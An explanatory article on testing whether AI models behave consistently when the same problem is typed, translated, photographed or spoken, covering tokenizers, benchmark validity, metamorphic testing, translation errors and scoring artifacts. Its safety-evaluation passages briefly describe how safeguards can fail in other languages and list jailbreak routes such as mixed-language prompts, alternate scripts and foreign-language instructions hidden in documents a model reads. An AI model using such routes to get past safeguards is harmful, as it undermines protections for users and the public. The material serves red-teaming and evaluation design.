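# Testing whether AI models behave the same when a problem is presented differently

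## How the same problem can reach a model in different forms

A large language model is a program that has learned, mostly from text, to generate a response to whatever a user sends it. Researchers and developers evaluate these models by posing a set of problems, scoring the responses and inferring how the model will behave in use. In many evaluations, each problem appears once, as typed English. But users also send screenshots and voice messages, write in other languages and phrase the same request differently. The inference therefore holds only if the model behaves much the same when the form changes.

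The product of 47 and 36 is 1,692, and users can ask a model for it in several ways. One user types "47 × 36" and another writes "forty-seven times thirty-six". A Swahili speaker types *Arobaini na saba mara thelathini na sita ni ngapi?* Someone else sends a picture of the typed question, or a recording of it read aloud. The model receives five different inputs, though a person who knew both languages would see a single problem.

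### What the model receives

Most language models process text as tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. According to Google's guide for Gemini developers, *Understand and count tokens*, a token is about four characters long. A short word like "cat" can be one token, and a long word takes several. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and computes with those.

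Different tokenizers split the same number in different places. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models receive 922,436.38. GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps 922, 436 and 38 whole, with the punctuation as separate tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's makes each digit a separate token. So 47 is one token for GPT-4o and two for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the user writes the number in words, neither model receives any digits.

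The Swahili sentence probably takes more tokens than its English counterpart. *The African Language Tax* (2026) applied OpenAI's o200k_base tokenizer to parallel texts and found 1.22 tokens per word for English, against a median of 2.29 for the African languages and a maximum of 10.87 for N'Ko. The usual explanation is that tokenizers are trained on the same text as the models, so they split languages that are rare in that text into more and shorter pieces. But token counts don't explain every difference between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) studied an internal pattern linked to a model's persona as an assistant. In Qwen3-32B, a language's share of web text predicted how closely this pattern resembled its English version, even after controlling for token counts.

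When a problem is presented as a picture, the model receives it as pixels. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of processing them in one model family. Most sizes use a vision encoder, a separate network that turns small square patches of the image into vectors. The 12-billion-parameter version has no such encoder and maps patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly into the space used for text tokens. The same model can also receive the same screenshot in more or less detail, depending on a setting. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and 4 models use 1,120 tokens for an image by default and 280 at the low setting.

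Sound reaches models in yet another form. Google DeepMind's 12-billion-parameter Gemma model splits a recording into 40-millisecond chunks, each a list of 640 numbers, and projects them directly into the same space as the text. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated audio encoder that emits about one token every 160 milliseconds. A three-second recording of the multiplication therefore becomes 75 chunks in the first model and about 19 tokens in the second, and neither sequence contains the numeral 47 as text.

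All these vectors end up in one network, but no step in the design turns the five inputs into a common form or checks that they lead to the same answer, so any consistency between them has to be learned. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) examines the result of that learning in Gemma 4 12B. The researchers gave the model additions and subtractions with results up to 99, as text and as rendered images, and kept only the problems it answered correctly in both forms. For each form, they found a small set of internal directions that control the answer. Replacing the values along those directions with values from another problem makes the model output that problem's result. Directions learned on one form recovered only 53.2% of this effect when reused on the same operation in the other form. After a rotation and a rescaling, the figure rose to 91.4%.

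The model thus arranges numbers in much the same way for text and for images, but along different internal directions. The outputs still matched in this experiment because it kept only sums the model got right in both forms. Because the internal directions differ, training has to make the answers agree, and developers treat this as a training goal. Qwen Team reports that spoken queries "remain more challenging than their text counterparts" and that its training rewards consistency across kinds of input.

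### Presentations and their effects

A *presentation* is the form in which a problem reaches a model: its wording, layout, character encoding, language or modality. *Modality* is the kind of signal that carries the content, such as text, image or speech. Two presentations are *equivalent* when they carry the same task-relevant information, so that the correct or intended response is the same. Equivalence depends on the task. For example, a recording of a multiplication question and the same question typed in numerals are equivalent if the task is to multiply, but not if the task is to copy the question with its punctuation.

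A *presentation effect* is a change in a model's behaviour caused by presenting a problem differently, not a difference in results due to scoring errors or chance. Chance matters because many models generate text partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

What an effect implies depends on the purpose of the test. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. If a model multiplies correctly when the problem is given in numerals but fails when it is given as a photograph, the model has the ability but doesn't show it with the photograph. A *safety evaluation* tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or otherwise acts as intended. It often probes a *safeguard*, which is training or a separate filter meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. In a safety evaluation, the presentation that produces the worst behavior matters most.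 If a model refuses a dangerous request in typed English but complies with a recording of it, the typed refusals are little assurance of safety, because the person asking can choose the form.

### Averages, individual questions and rankings

A test that uses two presentations can compare the average scores, the responses to individual questions, or the order in which several models finish. These can come apart. Suppose a model answers ten questions, first as typed text and then as pictures:

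| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Picture | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Both averages are 70%, but the results differ on questions 6 to 9. *Item-level consistency* is the share of questions on which the model responds the same way in every presentation. Here it is 60% if the model gives the same wrong answer to question 10 both times.

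Suppose the model gets *b* questions right only when they are typed and *c* right only when they are shown as pictures, out of *n* questions in total. The averages differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, while the share of questions that flip between right and wrong is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. Losses and gains can therefore cancel in the averages, but both count as flips. If both averages equal *p*, the share that flips can be at most twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This maximum is 60% when both averages are 70%, but only 4% when both are 98%.

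*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) generated 3,600 word problems and rewrote their quantities in exactly equivalent notation, such as 25% for 0.25. On 1,000 problems presented in both of those forms, Mistral Small 4 scored 91.6% with the original notation and 91.4% with percentages, but 44 problems went from right to wrong and 42 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model changed one answer in ten when it received identical prompts again. Across the five systems in the test, accuracy on the original notation ranged from 96.9% to 99.6%, while the share of problems that a system got right in every form ranged from 84.8% to 98.1%.

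Changing the form of a problem can also change how models rank. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, presented 10,000 multiplication problems as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They measured each problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits, which gives 16 for 47 × 36. They then estimated the difficulty at which each model's accuracy falls to one half. Grok 4.20 ranked second of six models on typed numerals, with an estimate of 69.9, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 68.6. When the numbers were written out in words and shown as images, Grok fell to fifth place with 50.8, and GPT-5.4 fell to 60.6. The estimates for the leader, Qwen3-VL-235B, were nearly the same in both forms (74.2 and 74.3).

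The exact ranking means little, because several of the estimates lie within two points of one another. Grok's 19-point drop is harder to dismiss. Misreading probably doesn't explain most of it, since Balter and colleagues found in separate checks that models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. A seventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors in any presentation over the same range and began to fail only on problems such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers. Testers therefore need to measure the effect of presentation separately for each model, using problems hard enough that the model sometimes fails.

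### From a score to a claim about use

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits such as personality, though imperfectly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare models. Kearns argues that users care whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file their taxes, and do not much care how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

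Someone who approves a tax assistant based on a typed benchmark is assuming that the score reflects a general ability to calculate, and that the assistant will show the same ability when given a photographed receipt. The benchmark may measure calculation from typed numerals very well and still be weak evidence about receipts. Adding more typed problems would make the score more precise, but it wouldn't show how the model handles photographs. Testing the model on photographs would, and so would evidence that it handles both forms alike.

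*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well existing benchmarks support inferences of this kind. The review started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword search and automated screening cut these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected and coded 445 benchmarks. The table gives the response formats and scoring methods they found. A benchmark can use more than one of each.

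| | Used at least partly | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| **Response format** | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response (a few words) | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Structured output such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| **Scoring method** | | |
| Exact match with a stored answer | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a stored answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
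| Judge model (a language model that grades responses) | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. The heavy use of exact matching is the most worrying figure for the study of presentation. Presenting a problem differently can change how a model writes its answer as well as which answer it reaches, and an exact-match scorer may count either change as a failure. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers check how format requirements affect scores and include rewordings of the same question, because models are known to be sensitive to wording.

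The review excluded benchmarks that require audio or video, so its figures do not cover spoken questions. It also misses tests that companies publish outside the conferences. The coding involved judgement, and agreement was moderate on a sample of 46 articles that two reviewers coded (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give).

### Two readings of a gap

Suppose a model scores 90% on typed questions and 70% on the same questions in another form, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The model's behaviour may depend on the form, or the test may be faulty because the two versions weren't equivalent or the scorer rejected good answers to one of them.

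When accuracy drops after a problem is rewritten, the fault can lie with the scoring program or with the model, and Atta-Duncan found both in one experiment. When quantities were written in scientific notation, GPT-OSS-20B initially scored only 1.7%. It had mostly answered in the same notation, with expressions like 1.494 × 10⁴, which the prompt had not ruled out but the scoring program could not parse. Once the program accepted that notation, the score was 98.8%. The same correction did not change Mistral Small 4's accuracy on problems that gave lengths or volumes in smaller units. It stayed at 69.9%, against 98.0% for the original units, and 265 of the model's 301 errors were off by an exact power of ten. For example, when asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, it answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

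Even when a model's behaviour really changes, what the change shows depends on the claim being tested. Reddy and colleagues rewrote 336 arithmetic expressions in 20 other numeral scripts, such as Bengali and Thai, keeping the rest of the prompt in English. The average accuracy of four large models from 2024 and 2025 fell by roughly 66 to 87%. Yet when the same models were asked in a separate task to convert such numerals into familiar digits, their average accuracies were 77 to 92%. Their arithmetic improved most when the prompt included a table matching each digit to its familiar counterpart. The low scores therefore understate what the models can do, but they are a fair guide to the results a user would get by typing Bengali numerals into an English prompt without a table.

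## Choosing which presentations to test and making them equivalent

The first step in designing an evaluation is to write down the claim the score has to support. "The model is good at arithmetic" is too vague to test. "The tax assistant adds up receipts correctly for its users in Kenya" names a product, a task and a group of people, which suggests testing photographs, voice messages and Swahili. The tester then lists the presentations in which users or attackers could pose the problem, chooses among them, writes a version of every question for each one, and checks that the versions pose the same problem.

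### Matching presentations to the claim

If the claim is about typical use, the tester should weight presentations by how often people use them. Suppose typed English makes up 60% of the tax assistant's requests in Kenya, photographs 25% and Swahili voice messages 15%. A test in typed English alone would miss 40% of requests. Before a product launches, the tester has to guess the weights, and should publish them so that others can recompute the score with their own.

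A developer who reports that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon is making a claim about the limit of the model's ability, and so needs to test it using the presentation in which it does best. Failure in an awkward presentation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, as Reddy and colleagues' results with unfamiliar numerals showed. The best presentation is not always in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that English-only tests may understate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge is mainly available in other languages. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

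A tester checking a safeguard needs to find the presentation where it is weakest, even if that presentation is rare in normal use, because an attacker could find it too. A single successful attack shows that the safeguard can fail, but refusals can't prove that it always holds, because an untried language or file type might still get through. Testers can still report which presentations they tried, how long they searched and how skilled they were, and limit their claim to attackers with similar skill and time.

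The presentation in which a model refuses least reliably may also be one in which it is less capable. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in Yoruba with a useless answer, the refusal has failed without helping the attacker. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants testers to distinguish failures to refuse from actual assistance. For the most serious risks, it recommends measuring *uplift*, which is how much further a user gets with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those resources also vary by language, since a web search in Yoruba finds different material than one in English.

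### From a long list to a feasible test

The list of presentations to test can start with the product's interface, which shows the languages, file types and kinds of recording the product accepts. The developers know how the product processes these inputs before they reach the model. Some products convert speech to text first, so testing the model directly on recordings would give misleading results about the product. The list soon grows too long to test in full, since ten languages, three modalities and five wordings already make 150 combinations.

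For languages, the Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers. There are more than 7,000 languages, and most current safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20.

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full capability |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability |
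| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum level of safety, with targeted research |

Tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get round a safeguard, should cover more languages than this, including some that few customers speak. The brief also lists attacks that a plan organised by language would miss, such as mixing languages in one prompt, spelling a request in another script, or hiding foreign-language instructions in a document the model will read. Testers should try combinations of language, cultural setting and the user's fluency or expertise, since a safeguard that handles each one separately may fail when they are combined.

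The brief gives no cut-offs and doesn't assign languages to tiers, and its criteria can conflict. For example, a language with a hundred million speakers may matter little to the groups most likely to attempt an attack. Testers have to resolve such conflicts based on the claim they want to support. Speaker numbers should count for more in a test of ordinary use, and relevance to likely attackers should count for more in a test of safeguards.

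Testers also have to decide whether to test the model, the product built on it, or both. Many products add classifiers, separate programs that block harmful requests or responses. The Frontier Model Forum notes that safety may degrade outside English because of the model, the classifiers or both, and recommends testing the model and product separately to locate the failure. Suppose the model alone complies with a dangerous request in both English and Hausa, while the product blocks it only in English. Testing only the product would reveal the classifier's gap in Hausa, but not that the model itself fails to refuse in either language.

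### Checking a relation between answers

A tester who has two versions of a problem can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. Software engineers developed this method in the 1990s and called it *metamorphic testing*. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) discusses programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. Confirming that a path is the shortest could take as much work as finding it. But if every link is the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A. The tester runs the program again with the ends swapped, and if the two distances differ, the program has an error.

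The example also shows that a carelessly defined relation can lead a tester to report errors in a correct program. The two paths may differ, because several can be equally short, so the tester must compare only the distances. In a network with one-way links, even the distances may correctly differ.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as an implication:

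*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

Here *f* is the system under test. If its inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, its outputs must satisfy the relation *R*ₒ. In a test of presentation, *R*ᵢ is "*x*₂ is an equivalent presentation of *x*₁" and *R*ₒ is usually "the answers are the same". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four steps: choose source inputs, transform them, run the system on both sets, and check whether the outputs satisfy *R*ₒ. It reviews 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models, including tests for invented facts, unfair treatment and unreliable code. Metamorphic testing suits these models because many of their tasks have no single correct answer to check against.

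Some relations require the answer to change. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, including rules that adding a negation should alter the answer and that replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment. An evaluation of presentation needs a few of these, because a model that answered "neutral" to everything would pass every test that only checks whether the answer stays the same.

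They then applied 36 of the relations to three models that are now old, among them GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, in about 560,000 tests. The models broke the relation in 18% of them. Because the source questions came with reference answers, the researchers could also compare the two kinds of check:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation held** | 53% | 27% |
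| **Relation broken** | 11% | 10% |

In 27% of the tests, the model got the original question wrong but still satisfied the relation, often by making a similar mistake twice, so consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. A conventional test on the original question would have found nothing wrong in the 11% where the model answered it correctly but violated the relation.

The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of the false alarms was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a program meant to add a spelling mistake changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Even a sound transformation may suit only some tasks. Zheng and colleagues give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" as a pair that should get the same label from a system that labels text only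 as positive, neutral or negative. If the system gives a score instead, "excellent" should probably score higher, so the pair can't be used to test whether the outputs match.

### Building the versions

The safest way to build versions is to generate them all from one stored item and change one thing at a time. If a program inserts the same numbers into a typed sentence, an image and a script for a speaker, no version can contain a number that the others lack. The instructions around the question should also stay fixed, because a clumsy translation of "give only the final number" could itself lower accuracy.

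To test different languages, the tester must also choose between translating existing questions and commissioning new ones from native speakers. The Frontier Model Forum favours native-written questions because translation can change the meaning and will miss harms that have no English counterpart. But new questions differ in content and difficulty, so the tester cannot tell whether the language caused a lower score. Translated questions can be compared item by item, though native-written ones give better evidence about use in a particular place.

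Translated tests are a better guide to local use for some subjects than for others. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam written in English, and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Ignoring ties, the translated MMLU and a set of Swedish university entrance and professional exams agreed on the order of about 19 in 20 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means they agree on every pair). The translated MMLU and a test about Swedish people and events agreed on about 3 in 4 (tau of 0.51).

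Good models tend to do well on everything, so the team also checked whether the translated score predicted the native one beyond what model size and reading ability in the language already explained. It clearly did in four of seven pairings. It added nothing significant for the Swedish facts, but the format may be part of the reason, since that was the only test without multiple-choice answers. Chinese results support the same conclusion. According to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on a native Chinese exam had a correlation of 0.682 with human judgements of models, against 0.473 and 0.487 for two translations of MMLU.

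A third option is to adapt the questions, replacing names, foods and festivals with local ones. If a language model does the adapting, the result depends on which model is used. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), three models adapted mathematics problems for seven languages, and all three made the same substitution in only 33.5% of 2,163 cases. Many of the alternatives were reasonable, but replacing a festival changes the question's content as well as its language. Adaptation is therefore better suited to testing local use than to measuring a presentation effect.

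### Checking that the versions match

The basic check for an image or recording is to have someone who hasn't seen the original problem transcribe what the image or recording contains, then compare the transcript with the original. Having the model transcribe it serves a different purpose, which is to show whether the model could read or hear a problem it failed to solve.

The usual check on a translation is to have someone else translate it back. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, did this for German questions in MGSM, a benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated from English into ten languages. Some of the errors changed the answer:

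| English original | Meaning of the German version |
|---|---|
| Every second glass is cheaper | Each additional glass is cheaper |
| How many girls are not in the scouts? | How many girls are in the scouts? |
| He rounds prices to the nearest dollar | He rounds prices up |
| An orange costs 5 less than a watermelon | An orange costs 5 times less |

Such errors had helped make the gap between languages look large. GPT-5 originally scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. Reading French-style numbers correctly (2.000 for two thousand) raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. The corrections also raised the English score by 2 points, which left a gap of 1.2.

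This method of repair probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Peter and colleagues looked for errors mainly in questions that most of the strong models had failed, and reworked those questions until models could solve them. They could therefore have rewritten correct translations that the models simply found hard. Their search also missed errors that didn't lower the score. One translation had Thursday instead of Tuesday, but most models guessed what was meant, so the researchers found the mistake only by reading the translation.

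Automatic checks catch some errors with little effort. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a program compared the numbers in each translated problem with those in the other versions. It found that the Chinese version of a problem about empty apartments was missing a quantity, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. The program couldn't detect a missing description if the numbers still matched. In another problem, a man's dogs have "13 puppies with spots", and the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The stored answer was 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and all twelve models scored zero on that set of problems in both languages.

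The error was found because native speakers and an automated grader had judged the models' reasoning very differently on those items, which led to a closer reading. One reviewer remarked, unprompted, that the spots were never mentioned. A better-designed review would have found the problem before any model was tested. In such a review, native speakers first solve each translated question without seeing the original or the stored answer, which exposes any mismatch immediately. They then compare the two texts for faults that don't change the answer.

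A version can contain the same information and still be harder, for example because its numbers are in Roman numerals or its recording has traffic in the background. A human control group shows how much harder it is for people. The tester gives each participant a random half of the questions in one presentation and the rest in the other. For a comparison of languages, the participants should be bilingual, because separate groups of speakers may differ in schooling as well as language. If people do equally well on both versions and the model doesn't, the versions are probably sound and the difference probably comes from the model. If people also do worse on one version, it may be defective or just difficult, and someone has to read the questions to find out which. The method is expensive for questions that only specialists can answer, and a small group will miss small differences.

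### When a different answer is right

All these checks assume that the right answer stays the same when the presentation changes. Sometimes, though, the form of a question contains relevant information, so changing the form can change the best answer. A user who asks which number to ring for the fire brigade is probably not in the United States. Rewriting the question in American English, with "call" and "fire department", removes that clue.

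Language gives the same kind of clue, but a weak one. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what the emergency number is or when the tax year ends. The questions were in 12 languages and never named a country. They often had several right answers, because a language can be official in many countries (French is official in 29). In languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses, although it was valid for only 26% of the question-and-country pairs. In most of these cases, the response also gave a correct local answer or the American answer happened to match one, but in 6.5% of responses the American answer replaced the local one.

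Models also use the language of a question to guess the user's country, even when that guess is risky. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven models 60 questions in English and Chinese about matters such as unemployment insurance. When told to give a single answer, the models applied American rules in 74.5% of the English responses and Chinese rules in 53.3% of the Chinese ones. Either set of rules would serve a Chinese speaker living in Germany badly. They recommend that a model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers.

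The simplest remedy is to put the location in every version. If the tester states in both the English and the Chinese question that the user works in Berlin, the answers should agree, and a difference is a presentation effect. To see what a model assumes when no location is given, the tester needs a list of acceptable answers for each version. The grading should then separate contradictions from legitimate local differences, as the scheme in *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) does.

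In some fields, experts disagree about which differences in a model's answers are legitimate. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect each culture's approach to medicine. Among language-technology researchers, 61% favored consistency, compared with 54% of medical professionals and 19% of anthropologists. The survey made respondents choose between two general positions. Much of the disagreement may disappear on specific questions, since screening guidelines vary by country but the way a drug works doesn't depend on the patient's language.

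*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) takes the stricter view that a model's stance on a cultural topic shouldn't change with the language if the user is the same person. This view is easier to defend because a bilingual user's circumstances don't change when they switch languages. Testers can apply it by describing the same user in every version and expecting the same answer.

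Local law can change what a safety test measures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, in which one prompt tested whether models would help to misuse T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The evaluators of the Cantonese version judged responses under Canadian law. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping was no longer wrong.

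Speech carries information that a transcript leaves out. If someone says "I'm fine" in a shaking voice, a model that responds with concern to the recording but not to the transcript may be right both times. To make the two versions equivalent, the tester can have an actor read the line neutrally or add a description of the voice to the transcript. Neither is necessary for a multiplication problem, because the speaker's mood doesn't affect the answer.

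## Changing the wording and layout without being misled by the scoring

Once the versions match, the tester runs them and compares the scores. The easiest comparison keeps the prompt in typed English and changes only its wording or layout. Early studies of this kind reported very large effects, partly because of how they scored the answers.

### The early findings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting details such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They sampled ten layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and computed the *spread*, the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Changing the layout could also reverse which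 model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least two points in another. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 200 paraphrases for most tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first with one instruction and ninth with another. Chance probably contributed to the most extreme cases, because the researchers picked them from thousands of pairs of instructions and ran each instruction on only 100 questions. But chance doesn't explain all the differences, since the choice of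 instruction made a significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases.

These studies used scoring methods that can mark a right answer wrong. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities of the possible answers, and found even larger spreads when they checked whether the response began with the expected text. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks.

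### How a scorer marks a right answer wrong

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Log-likelihood scoring* compares the probabilities of the letters A to D after a question and counts the most probable letter as the answer, without having the model write a response. This takes little compute and always produces an answer, but it assumes that the model would begin its response with one of those letters. If the prompt asks for a response in the form "I have chosen option B", the model will probably begin with "I", and the small probabilities left for the letters may not favour the option it would have gone on to name. Numbering the options instead of lettering them causes a similar problem if the program still looks for letters.

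*Rigid answer matching* does use the response, but it accepts only certain strings. If the stored answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", an exact-match program gives no credit. A softer method that counts shared words gives half credit.

Both kinds of error become more or less common as the prompt changes, because some prompts elicit the expected form more often than others.

### *Flaw or Artifact?*

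Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models, four small open ones and three from OpenAI and Google, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, most of them paraphrases by GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates differed in wording, option labels (letters or numbers) and the form of response they asked for. The researchers scored the models with the conventional program where one existed, which meant log-likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice questions. They also gave a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each question with its stored answer and the model's written response, and had it decide whether the two answers matched.

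The largest contrast was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Guessing among four options would also score 25%, so with the worst template the letter probabilities apparently carried almost no information about the model's answer.

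The rankings became steadier too. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates rank the models in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's responses on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
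|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the four open models, the NarrativeQA row compares four models that could process its long stories, and the last two rows compare all seven.

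On MATH, the conventional program simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, and its rankings were as steady as the judge's. So a program can score reliably if it accepts equivalent answers. The improvement also isn't limited to recent models. For Llama-2-7B, from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 when the judge replaced the program.

The result is weaker for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Using the judge raised the correlation for the four open models only to 0.50. Adding the three stronger commercial models brings it to 0.90, probably because they are far enough ahead to be easy to tell apart from the rest. The lower figure is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between two similar models.

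Hua and colleagues conclude that the choice of template has minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their human grading supports this for average scores but not for individual questions. Three students graded responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others for 24 of the 50 questions.

The 52% sounds worse than it is, because 12 templates give a model's result many chances to change. If a model departed from its usual result on a question only 5% of the time, independently for each template, its correctness would be the same under all 12 on just 54% of questions. A fairer measure is how often correctness differs between two templates. The students' grades on GPQA had a Fleiss' kappa across templates of 0.67, which implies that correctness differed between two randomly chosen templates on at most 16%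 of the questions. Disagreement at that rate would still mean the models are sensitive to the prompt.

The GPQA check covers only one fairly small model, and the researchers report no repeat runs of an unchanged prompt. They had the models choose the most probable token at every step, which removes most randomness but not always all of it. Poor scoring probably caused most of the large swings in average scores, but some instability on individual questions seems real, especially where the model is unsure.

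### Judge models have prompts too

Replacing a rigid program with a judge model helps only if the judge scores consistently. Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, and got nearly identical results. They didn't report rewording the judge's instructions, but two studies from 2026 did.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each grading task. When they ran an unchanged prompt five times, the verdicts nearly always agreed (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89). Across the five wordings, the average kappa was between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the task. Human graders using the same wordings had a kappa of 0.80. The wording could also change which model ranked first. When a judge graded four models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, GPT-4o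 finished anywhere from first to third. But with only 100 samples per task, models of similar quality can easily swap places. On one dialogue test, the order never changed.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) separated the effect of wording from chance more carefully. They sent 880 items to 25 judge models, using each of two wordings twice. They measured the effect of rewording as the agreement between two runs of the same wording minus the agreement between different wordings. This drop in agreement averaged 18 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 6 points when they decided whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 points when they chose the better of two responses or the more relevant of two passages. After the researchers allowed for the tendency of models from the same company to share weaknesses, only the drops for coherence and truth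 clearly exceeded 2 points, which they had set as the smallest effect of practical interest.

Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high and low, the loss fell from 18 points to 7. A tester who needs to know whether an answer is correct should therefore ask the judge for a yes or no.

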